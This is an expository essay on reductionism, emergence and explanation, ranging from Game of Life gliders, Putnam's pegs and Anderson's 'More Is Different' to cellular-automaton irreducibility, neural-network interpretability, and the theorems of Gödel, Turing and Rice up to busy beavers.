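· · ■ ·    ■ · ■ ·    · · ■ ·    · ■ · ·    · · ■ ·
■ ■ ■ ·    · ■ ■ ·    ■ · ■ ·    · · ■ ■    · · · ■
· · · ·    · ■ · ·    · ■ ■ ·    · ■ ■ ·    · ■ ■ ■
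```

At the first step, for example, the live cell in the top row has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead cell at the left of the second row has three, so it becomes live. After four steps, the original pattern reappears one cell down and one cell to the right.

The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, and each cell depends only on its neighbours. The shifted pattern must therefore keep repeating the same four steps for as long as it meets no other live cells. After 4n steps, it will be n cells further down and n cells further right. People call this pattern a *glider*.

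The rule contains neither the word "glider" nor any notion of movement. Cells do not move, and only one of the five starting cells is live at step 4. To derive that a glider moves, we first have to define a glider as any of four arrangements of live cells surrounded by dead cells. Unlike Nagel's postulate about temperature, this is just a definition, but the derivation needs it.

The definition of a glider also makes the derivation explanatory. Someone who knows that a glider moves one cell down and one across every four steps can work out that it will move 1,000 cells in each direction after 4,000 steps, without applying the rule 4,000 times. They can also explain why the distance doesn't depend on where the glider started. Not every pattern has such a shortcut, and for some the only known method is to run the rule.

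### Pegs, foxes and rabbits

Some philosophers argue that an account of the smallest parts is often the wrong explanation even when we have it. The best-known example is in Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975). A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch wide. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid, and the peg is narrower than the square hole but about 1.33 inches from corner to corner (15/16 × √2), which is too wide for the round one. In principle, a physicist could deduce which hole the peg goes through from the positions of all the particles in the peg and board. Putnam thought this deduction would either explain nothing or be a terrible explanation, because it would bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

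In 1958, Oppenheim and Putnam described an ideal of unified science in which the laws of every science reduce to those of a single one. Putnam later changed his mind and argued that the same higher-level property can have many different physical bases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he used this to argue against identifying each kind of mental state with one kind of physical state. If creatures with very different nervous systems can all feel pain, then pain isn't identical to any one kind of physical state. Pegs made of wood, steel and plastic also differ physically but behave alike.

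In *Forms of explanation*, Garfinkel (1981) gives a similar example about foxes and rabbits. Why did a fox eat this rabbit? One answer is that there were a lot of foxes. Another describes the paths of the rabbit and the fox that caught it. The second answer explains why this fox ate the rabbit at this place and time. Although it seems more precise, we usually want to know why the rabbit was eaten rather than not eaten.

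Suppose there are 100 foxes, each with an independent 2% chance of catching the rabbit during the summer. The rabbit's chance of being caught is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 86.7%. Without the fox that caught it, the chance would still have been 86.5%. With half as many foxes, it would have been 64%. Someone who wants to save rabbits therefore needs to know how many foxes there are.

Elliott Sober defends the detailed answers in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), where he distinguishes explaining too much from not explaining at all. It would be wrong to say that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, since its colour makes no difference. The particles do make a difference, and finding them boring doesn't show that they explain nothing.

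Putnam could reply that the particles fail the same test as the colour. If we changed them but kept the peg's size and rigidity, it would still go through the square hole. Sober answers that this comparison is unfair, because nobody can change the peg's size while leaving all its particles as they are.

Sober also points out that details can improve an explanation. Suppose cigarettes contain one of two harmful substances, one giving smokers a 20% chance of lung cancer and the other 10%. If half of smokers inhale each substance, knowing only that a woman smoked gives a probability of 15%. Naming the substance she inhaled gives the right figure for her, either 20% or 10%, and may help her doctors choose a treatment. Sober considers the choice between broad and detailed explanations a matter of taste.

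It may be a matter of taste for one peg, but it is less so when we want to explain a pattern, such as why pegs of this size go through the square hole whatever they are made of. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that physics could offer only a list, with one law for wood, another for steel, and so on, joined by "or", and that such a list is not a law. Sober replies that a derivation with many "or"s can still explain. The derivation would be valid, but like running a network on every possible input, it would go through the cases one by one without showing what they have in common.

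In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg objects that Putnam asks too much of reductionists. An explanation can be unrevealing, and a reduction arguably requires only a derivation. Putnam had also argued that sciences such as economics are independent of physics, because deriving their laws would require facts that are accidental as far as physics is concerned. Lugg points out that derivations within physics require such facts too. To derive Kepler's laws from Newton's, even approximately, we have to add that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that they are far apart.

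The physicist Steven Weinberg defended reductionism differently in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He thought that if we keep asking why, our explanations lead down to a few fundamental laws, together with some historical accidents. This is a claim about how nature is ordered, and it doesn't require anyone to do biology or economics by calculating what particles do.

Weinberg's arrows start from the rigidity of the peg in Putnam's example, since explaining it requires knowing about the forces between the peg's atoms. Putnam accepted that rigidity could be deduced from the peg's structure. But the arrows do not replace the geometric explanation. A square with sides of 15/16 of an inch would be too wide for a 1-inch circle under any laws of physics, as long as ordinary geometry held.

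### "More Is Different"

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) fully accepts reductionism, meaning that all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, obeys the same basic laws. He denies what he calls the *constructionist* hypothesis, that we could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Large collections of particles have new properties. Anderson was also arguing with particle physicists about which sciences are fundamental, and he considers the research needed to understand these properties just as fundamental as theirs.

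Anderson's simplest example is ammonia. Chemists describe its molecule as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom on top of a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively charged, so the molecule should have a negative end and a positive end. But as a student, he learned a proof that nothing in an unchanging state can have such ends, because the laws of physics treat both directions alike.

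The solution is that the pyramid does not last. The nitrogen passes through the triangle and back about 30 billion times a second by quantum tunnelling. The unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image, so it has no negative end.

As molecules get heavier, they turn inside out less often. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, does so at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride do it, although in theory it should eventually. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms can't reasonably be expected to turn inside out, so chemists treat left-handed and right-handed sugars as different substances. These molecules are not symmetrical, even though the laws governing them still are. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*, and it also accounts for crystals and magnets.

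Anderson challenges his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without using the idea of a pyramid, even though no unchanging state of the molecule has that shape. Chemists can now calculate ammonia's inversion rate accurately, but the usual method first calculates the energy for fixed positions of the atoms, which reintroduces the pyramid.

His other main example is superconductivity, in which some cold metals conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists had all the necessary laws for 30 years before they explained it. This is good evidence that having the laws is not enough to find an explanation. It is weaker evidence that the explanation lies outside the laws, because physicists did eventually derive superconductivity from the behaviour of electrons, once they had the idea that electrons in such metals form pairs.

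The glider fits Anderson's argument too. Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed it while following another pattern's development, and did not deduce it from the rule. Once someone has pointed it out, anyone can derive it from the rule in a few minutes. Anderson likewise expects building up from the parts to be all but impossible, while analysing a known behaviour into its parts may be very fruitful.

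### A chip with no hidden parts

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how far complete data about the parts can take researchers who do not yet know what to look for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from 1975 that powered early Apple and Atari machines. They could record and change each of its 3,510 transistors. For behaviour, they used the first moments of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then studied the chip as neuroscientists study a brain:

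| Method | What it found | Why this did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the connections | Groups of transistors with similar wiring | The wiring did not show what the groups compute |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped some of them | A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does not contain anything about Donkey Kong |
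| Relating activity to what is on the screen | Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel | These transistors do not have the job of handling brightness |
| Comparing pairs of transistors | Mostly weak correlations | Transistors can work together closely without any pair being strongly correlated |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in recordings of brains | Averages mix up circuits with different jobs |
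| Summarising all the activity with a few patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Recognising the match required knowing about these signals already |

Unlike the brain, this chip already has a good explanation. Engineers group its transistors into *logic gates*, which do operations such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". They group gates into adders and into registers, which store numbers, and explain the chip's instructions by how these units work together. If only Donkey Kong fails without a certain transistor, that transistor might belong to an adder that the other games did not use in those first moments. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy of transistors, gates and larger units.

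The test may be harsh on neuroscientists. Brains evolved, and they often keep working after losing a cell, whereas a chip may stop if it loses one transistor. The test also covered only three behaviours, all of them games, and researchers who could write their own small programs for the chip would learn much more. But these objections are about how to find the right groups of transistors, and they give no reason to think that more recordings of single transistors would have helped.

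### Choosing the parts of a neural network

For a neural network, the obvious group to start with is the neuron, which combines many weights. According to Williams and colleagues, early research on image classifiers suggested that single neurons stood for things such as "red" or "vertical edge". In larger networks, neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now attribute this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

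A small example shows how it could work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, 120° from the others:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect A, a later neuron can take the first number and replace negative values with zero. It outputs 1 if only A is present, and 0 if only B or only C is. Similar calculations detect B and C. But if A and B are both present, the numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the neuron outputs 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who recorded only the first number would see it change for all three features and could not tell B from C.

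In a space with thousands of dimensions, a network can fit in far more directions than it has neurons, with much less interference between them. So researchers have proposed directions as the basic components instead of neurons. They usually find these directions, called features, with a sparse autoencoder, and which ones they find depends on the settings they choose. In *feature splitting*, for example, an autoencoder with a few thousand features might have one for bridges, while an autoencoder with many more might have separate ones for suspension bridges and railway bridges.

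Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition, and feature splitting looks like a failure only if there is one. They also warn that researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for the property it represents. The claim that a certain direction represents bridges is like Nagel's connecting postulate about temperature. It links the word "bridge", which is not in the description of the network, to a direction that is, and it needs its own evidence.

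### Are language models' abilities emergent?

People call an ability *emergent* when a system has it and its parts do not, but they often use the word to make a stronger claim. Havlík argues that language models' abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics and biology, and that nobody can derive them analytically from what the neurons do. For example, no single neuron recognises cats, because that ability is spread across the weights of the whole network. The neurons' operations are also non-linear. If they were linear, we could merge any number of layers into one, and the network could not learn complicated patterns.

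Havlík is right that these abilities belong to the whole network, but a watchmaker can explain how a watch tells the time even though no single gear does. Non-linearity doesn't rule out a derivation either, since the network that adds modulo 113 has non-linear neurons, and Nanda and colleagues could still describe how it gets its answers. Havlík argues more convincingly that it is practically impossible to predict from a large model's neurons which abilities will appear. This is close to Anderson's claim about construction, and it doesn't settle whether researchers can explain an ability once they have seen it.

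In discussions of language models, "emergent" can also mean that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum counts as correct only if all ten digits are right, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 90% and then 99%. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole sum right rises from 11% to 35% and then 90%, so the score jumps even though the skill improves steadily. Havlík considers such debates about scoring irrelevant because he is interested in what changes inside the network.

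David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell (2025) propose a more useful standard in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They take emergence to mean that a few higher-level variables can replace a much more detailed description of a system, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Gliders meet this standard. A sudden jump in a language model's score is not enough, because it doesn't show that such variables exist.

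The network that adds modulo 113 comes close to meeting it. If its basic components are the weights, a complete description of them is enough to calculate the answer to every sum, but it doesn't explain why any of those answers comes out. A few lines of trigonometry explain why 100 + 30 gives 17 if the components are groups of neurons that share a frequency. Researchers who choose these larger components still have to show that the weights produce them, and this is the issue in the disagreement over whether such networks add angles or take midpoints.

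## When the system may be its own shortest description

A few lines of trigonometry can replace a very long list of weights in describing the network that adds modulo 113. But in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that for a complicated enough system, the simplest description of what it does may be the system itself.

Von Neumann started from a 1943 result by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about simplified neurons that are either on or off. They showed that a network of these neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. For simple behaviour, the description is usually easier to handle than the network. A second lecture, *Rigorous Theories of Control and Information* (1949), discusses a small circuit with two inputs, a and b, whose behaviour is simpler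 to describe in a sentence than with a diagram of its neurons. Once b has followed a 256 times, the circuit responds to b whether or not a occurs.

Recognising triangles is harder to describe. A description that starts with three straight lines joined at their ends has to be extended, because people also recognise triangles with curved sides and triangles made only of three dots or a shaded area. Each addition makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise. To describe the whole ability, we would have to say what makes any two pictures look alike, which von Neumann called "visual analogy". He thought nobody could say whether that description would take thousands of volumes or millions.

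He compared this with the size of the part of the brain that handles vision. Using the figures of the time, he took the brain to have about 10 billion neurons and assigned a fifth of them to vision. That gives about two billion relays, or on-off switches, that only organise what we see. He saw no reason to assume that visual analogy can be described more simply than by describing those relays and their connections.

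In 1949 he made the stronger claim that a description of an automaton's behaviour is shorter than its wiring diagram when the automaton is simple, but longer when it is very complicated. He cited a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel in support, though he admitted he was "twisting" it a little.

### Gödel's reply

Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, did not know of any such theorem. He considered Gödel's 1936 result that some statements have much shorter proofs in a stronger logical system. But this seemed to be the opposite of what von Neumann needed, which was for descriptions to get longer at the higher level. Burks wrote to Gödel to ask what von Neumann could have meant.

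Gödel answered that they had never discussed it and that he could only guess. His guess was the theorem that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences, which he also considered the real reason for his incompleteness theorems. In some cases, then, describing what a mechanism does requires more abstract terms than describing the mechanism. But Gödel added that this implies nothing about how many symbols the description needs. With the more abstract terms, it may well be shorter.

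Gödel thought that Alan Turing's universal machine, which can carry out the program of any other machine, fitted von Neumann's idea better. Its design is finite, but Turing had proved that no procedure can predict its behaviour for every program. A complete description of that behaviour would therefore have to go through infinitely many cases one by one. He suggested that the universal machine might be the limiting case of a pattern that also holds for finite mechanisms, and that this would lead to von Neumann's conjecture.

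Gödel's reply supports less than von Neumann claimed. Gödel pointed out that his own example depends on counting a description as complete only if it gives a procedure for settling every question about the behaviour. He also gave no argument that finite mechanisms approach the limiting case, and the letter does not discuss vision.

Suppose a circuit has 100 switches and 99 logic gates, and its lamp lights when an odd number of switches are on. A table of its behaviour would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), making it far longer than the wiring diagram. But the odd-number rule describes the behaviour completely and is shorter than the table or the diagram. Von Neumann is right about the visual brain only if no such rule exists for vision, and neither he nor Gödel showed this.

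The conjecture also depends on whether a wiring diagram counts as a description of behaviour. If it does, because anyone could work out the behaviour from it, the shortest description cannot be longer than the diagram. The 1948 claim could still be true, but the stronger 1949 claim could not. Even the 1948 claim would be hard to establish for a particular system, because Chaitin's theorem severely limits our ability to prove that no shorter description exists.

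### Derivable only by simulation

A system can also have a very short description, like the rule of the Game of Life, and still do things that nobody knows how to predict without running it.

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, built a definition on this. A property of a whole system is *weakly emergent* if someone can derive it from the rule for the parts and the external conditions, such as the starting pattern, but only by simulating the system. The movement of a glider hardly qualifies, since four steps and a short argument settle it for ever. Bedau's example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells:

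```
· ■ ■
■ ■ ·
· ■ ·
```

In Conway's Game of Life, a five-cell starting pattern called the R-pentomino spreads irregularly, leaving debris and sending out gliders. Simulation shows that it stops growing after 1,103 steps, when only stationary patterns, blinking patterns and departing gliders remain. But nobody knows how to work this out from the starting pattern without running the rule.

Bedau contrasts weak emergence with *strong emergence*, in which the whole has causal powers that do not come from its parts. He finds that idea "uncomfortably like magic". Weak emergence needs no such powers, because the rule for single cells produces everything that happens on the grid.

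*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some philosophers, including Wilson in 2013, object that Bedau's definition describes only the limits of our knowledge. Bedau had tried to rule this out by writing that the definition depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found, and that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate the system. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help us apply it, because for the R pentomino we know only that nobody has found a shorter derivation.

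Bedau accepts that a derivation by simulation often makes a poor explanation. It is full of accidental details and can be too long for anyone to take in. It can also hide a simpler explanation that would apply to other systems.

### When is there no shortcut?

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* for systems whose future nobody can calculate much faster than the systems produce it. His main examples were rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, of these *elementary* rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

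Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The patterns can look complicated, but we can calculate later steps without working through every step in between. If we apply the rule twice, the influence of the middle cell cancels out, and a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells two places away was black at the start. Likewise, after 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of 2 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells that many places away was black at the start. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, we can calculate step 1,000 in six jumps.

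Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) was black. This rule is hardly more complicated, but its patterns look random and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) distinguishes between there being no shortcut and nobody having found one.

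Proving that no shortcut exists requires an exact definition of irreducibility. Wolfram's original idea was that one must go through all the earlier steps to reach step n. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) explains why this is not exact enough. A program might reach step n through slightly different steps that take just as long, and the system should still count as irreducible.

The improved definition treats the system as a function f, where f(n) is its state at step n. The function is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) has to produce, in order, results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ that are close to the states f(1), f(2), …, f(n). A result rᵢ is close to f(i) if a further program can turn it into f(i) in a time of about T ÷ n, where T is the time the fastest possible program takes to list f(1) to f(n), and T ÷ n is therefore the average time per step.

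Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proved that if a system's behaviour is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its nth state can be faster than the simulation. The open question is which systems the theorem applies to:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No general method can tell, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will die out | Proved |
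| Nobody can compute an irreducible function faster than by simulation | Proved |
| At least one function is irreducible by the formal definition | Unproved, according to Zwirn |
| Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, is irreducible | Unproved, according to Zwirn |
| Most elementary rules with complicated patterns are irreducible | Wolfram's hypothesis, based on numerical experiments |

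Zwirn considers irreducibility the essence of emergence. If so, the best-known examples of emergence are still only candidates. One of these is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of white and black squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. Starting on an all-white grid, it wanders for some 10,000 steps, then begins to repeat a 104-step pattern that takes it away in a straight line. Zwirn stresses that nobody could have predicted this from the rule. But once the repetition has started, we can calculate the ant's position a million steps later with a single division. So a system can seem to have no shortcut for thousands of steps and then turn out to have one.

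### Predicting less

Even if no shortcut predicts a system's exact state, there may be one that predicts a less detailed description of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for such shortcuts in Wolfram's 256 rules. They divided the row of cells into blocks of equal size, gave each block a single colour according to its contents, and looked for a simpler rule that governs the blocks. They required that running the original rule and then grouping the cells always give exactly the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule.

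Rule 146 shows how this works. A cell becomes black if all three cells were black, or if exactly one of its two neighbours was black and the other two cells were white. The patterns look random. Here are three steps, starting from nine black cells, with the row divided into blocks of three:

```
start    · · ·   ■ ■ ■   ■ ■ ■   ■ ■ ■   · · ·
step 1   · · ■   · ■ ■   ■ ■ ■   ■ ■ ·   ■ · ·
step 2   · ■ ·   · · ■   ■ ■ ■   ■ · ·   · ■ ·
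step 3   ■ · ■   · ■ ·   ■ ■ ■   · ■ ·   ■ · ■
```

Suppose we call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. The row then starts with three black blocks, and after three steps only the middle one is left. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the blocks always follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. A run of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps. We can work out that a run of 101 blocks will be gone after 51 such rounds, or 153 steps, but we can't use the same calculation to predict the small patterns around it.

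Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarser versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. They suspect they would have succeeded with these too with more computing power. Many of the 240 rules behave simply, but some produce random-looking patterns, and one of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation.

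The discarded information was of two kinds. Some details are *irrelevant*, meaning that changing them makes no lasting difference even to the individual cells. Others are *relevant*, and changing them can alter the individual cells without limit, although the blocks behave as before:

| Original rule | Coarser version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | Rule 128, with blocks of three | Everything except which blocks are completely black, including relevant details |
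| 146 | A rule with 62 colours, with blocks of six | Two irrelevant distinctions among the 64 possible blocks |
| 184, a model of cars on a one-lane road | A rule with three colours, with blocks of two | Which of the two places a single car occupies |
| 110 | A rule with 63 colours, with blocks of six | One irrelevant distinction |
| 110 | Rule 0, under which every cell turns white | Everything except whether a block has one particular pattern |
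| A universal rule with 14 colours | A rule with four colours that never change | Everything except three kinds of lasting structure |

The step from rule 110 to rule 0 is exact but almost useless. Rule 110 can never produce a certain pattern of five cells, so that pattern can occur only at the start, and the coarser rule correctly predicts that it will be gone one round later. The result for the universal rule is more interesting, but Albert and Culik, who designed that rule, left part of it unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the gaps in a way that made the coarser description work.

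They also argue that simple large-scale behaviour should be common. A table of what large blocks do is enormous, but a short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table must be highly structured. They suspect this structure is why coarser versions are so easy to find. If they are right, almost every rule has a coarser version at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and they say they cannot prove it.

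Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complicated a physical system is, because physicists seldom want to know what every particle does. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the irreducibility hypothesis is false. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, and they could not find a coarser rule for rule 30. Rule 110 also shows that finding an exact coarser rule is not enough, because the coarser rule has to keep something we want to know.

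### Is what a network has learned understandable?

Von Neumann's worry applies more directly to neural networks than Wolfram's does. A network computes each output in a fixed number of layers, so even a large model can choose its next token without a long simulation. But the weights are a very long description of the network's behaviour, and there may be no shorter one. Lillicrap and Kording report that image classifiers are hard to compress, which is some evidence for this, and von Neumann's example also came from vision. A short training recipe doesn't show that a shorter description exists, because it leaves out the data.

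Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for something better. They state their principle of explanatory optimism, that people can understand all or most of what matters in a network's behaviour, without an argument, but elsewhere in the paper they connect explanation with compression in a way that suggests one:

1. A network generalises to new cases only to the extent that it has learned regularities in its training data. Networks trained on random data can memorise them but never learn to generalise.
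2. Regularities make a shorter description possible. We can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions, for example, with an equation and its starting position and speed.
3. So if a network generalises, what it has learned has a description shorter than a list of its answers.
4. Good explanations are short descriptions of this kind, so there is something in the network for researchers to find and explain.

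The third step is sound, but it establishes less than it seems to. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. A model with a billion weights fits in a two-gigabyte file, so it is already a far shorter description of its own behaviour than a list of its answers to every such text. The argument therefore shows that some short description exists, but that description could be the network itself, as von Neumann suspected.

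The fourth step has a different gap, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out themselves. A zip file is shorter than the document it encodes, but nobody understands the document better by reading the zip file. They conclude that an explanation must be a compression that helps people understand, which leaves open whether every generalising network has such a compression. Rule 30 is a clearer case. Eight black or white entries describe it completely, and anyone can learn them in a minute, but nobody can see from them what the pattern will look like after 1,000 steps.

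A helpful explanation can also be longer than the shortest description. For example, it helps to add, when explaining rule 90, that the middle cell cancels out, although this already follows from the rule. So researchers who look only for the shortest account of a network may miss the one people would understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare their principle to Turing's discovery that one universal machine can imitate all the others. They suggest that people may be universal in a similar way, able to understand any intelligence in the same "explanatory complexity class", but they leave defining these classes to later work. The comparison may not support optimism about human understanding. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a network, but would only be imitating the network, not understanding it. Gödel also used the universal machine as his example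 of a mechanism whose behaviour has no complete finite description.

The principle is easier to defend because it covers only *important* behaviour. People might never find a short account of everything a language model does, but they could still understand how it adds numbers or keeps track of names, much as rule 128 accounts for only the solid blocks in rule 146. But if researchers decide what is important only after they see what they can explain, no evidence could count against the principle. To test it, they would have to choose the behaviour in advance and then see how much of it they can predict from an account people can follow.

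## What incompleteness and computational cost rule out

Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut, but logicians proved in the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about completely specified systems, and that some true statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. People sometimes conclude from this that a system can behave in ways nobody could ever explain, even if they knew everything about its parts.

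### Gödel's first theorem

To a logician, a *theory* is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. According to the theorem, there is a statement that a theory neither proves nor refutes if:

- the theory is consistent, so its axioms do not lead to a contradiction;
- a computer program could list its axioms;
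- it includes a modest amount of arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

Each condition of the incompleteness theorem is necessary. An inconsistent theory proves every statement. If we took every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom, the theory would be complete, but no program could list its axioms. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement it can express.

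For the proof, Gödel gave each statement and each proof a code number, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement, G, that is true exactly if the theory contains no proof of G. Suppose someone did prove G in the theory. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, which the theory's arithmetic can reproduce, so the theory would also prove that G has a proof, and therefore that G is false. It would be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, G has no proof in it, which makes G true. A theory that proves no falsehoods cannot refute G either. (Rosser used a slightly different statement, for which consistency is enough.)

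Gödel's second theorem follows from the argument above. A theory with a little more arithmetic can reproduce that argument and prove "If this theory is consistent, G is true." If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

### Turing's and Rice's theorems

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step it reads one cell and follows a rule, such as this one from Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation's Limits*: if the cell contains a 0, replace it with a 1, move one cell to the right and go to rule C. One instruction makes the machine halt, but some machines never reach it and run for ever.

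Turing proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will eventually halt, as Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth 'Busiest Beaver'* explains. Suppose there were a program HALTS(p, x) that always correctly answered whether program p halts on input x. We could then write another program, D:

```
D(p):  if HALTS(p, p) answers "yes", run for ever
       if HALTS(p, p) answers "no", halt
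```

With its own text as input, D runs for ever if HALTS answers that it will halt, and halts if HALTS answers that it will run for ever. HALTS is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

This makes the halting problem *undecidable*, which is a fact about the whole class of questions. For any single machine, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which.

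Turing's result also implies a version of Gödel's. Suppose a program can list all of a theory's proofs, and the theory proves every true statement of the form "This machine never halts" and no false ones. We could then find out whether any machine halts by running it while listing the proofs, until either the machine halted or a proof appeared that it never would. Turing showed that no method can do this for every machine, so if the theory proves no false statements of this form, it must leave some true ones unproved.

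In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of whether a machine squares its input. Suppose a test could always determine this. For any machine M, we could write a program that takes a number n, runs M, and then outputs n². This program squares its input if M halts and never outputs anything if M does not, so the test would also determine whether M halts.

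Rice's theorem covers every question about the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, except questions with the same answer for all programs. It doesn't cover questions such as whether a program has more than 100 instructions. It's also still possible, and often easy, to prove that a particular program squares its input.

### Does unprovable mean inexplicable?

We can set out the argument from incompleteness as follows:

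1. To explain a system's behaviour, we must derive it from the laws and conditions that govern its components.
2. The theory in which we derive it meets Gödel's conditions.
3. Such a theory leaves some statements unsettled.
4. Some of those statements describe the system's behaviour.
5. What we cannot derive in this theory, we cannot derive at all.
6. So some of the system's behaviour has no explanation.

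Premise 1 is close to Hempel's model, and people such as Woodward, who prefer causal or structural explanations, can reject it. So even if the rest of the argument works, it only restricts derivational explanation.

Premise 2 limits the argument to theories stated in a formal language. In *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), the logician Torkel Franzén criticises people who apply the theorem to things like the Bible or a constitution, which lack axioms and rules of inference in the required sense. A mathematical theory of Turing machines or neural networks meets the conditions.

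Premise 3 states Gödel's theorem without specifying what the unsettled statements are about. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that Gödel proved there can never be a mathematical "theory of everything". Physicists use the same phrase for a theory of all particles and forces. Franzén accepts that the equations of physics cannot settle every statement of arithmetic, but points out that this doesn't show whether those equations describe the physical world completely.

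Premise 4 therefore needs separate support. In 2004 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in the *New York Review of Books* that physics is inexhaustible because its laws include the rules of mathematics, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. The logician Solomon Feferman replied that this doesn't follow, since physicists need only a small part of mathematics to apply their laws. He had argued earlier that nearly all the mathematics used in present-day science can be derived in a theory no stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. So the existence of unsettled statements is no reason to expect any of them to describe a physical system such as a planet or a bridge.

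Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook, and it does not follow from Gödel's theorem. As Franzén stresses, a statement is undecidable only *in a given theory*. We can always get another theory that proves the statement by adding it as an axiom. Franzén also warns against saying that people can see that G is true when the theory cannot prove it. In general, we know only that G is true *if* the theory is consistent, and the theory proves this conditional too.

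### Every machine with five states

Small Turing machines are a good test of these premises, because they are completely specified and some of them really do behave in ways that standard mathematics cannot prove. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with n rules, or *states*, can run on a tape of zeros before it halts. We call the longest such run S(n). With two states, for example, the record holder is:

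| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. The longest-running two-state machine that halts takes six steps, so S(2) = 6. No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could tell whether any n-state machine halts on a tape of zeros by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. But no program can decide this for every machine.

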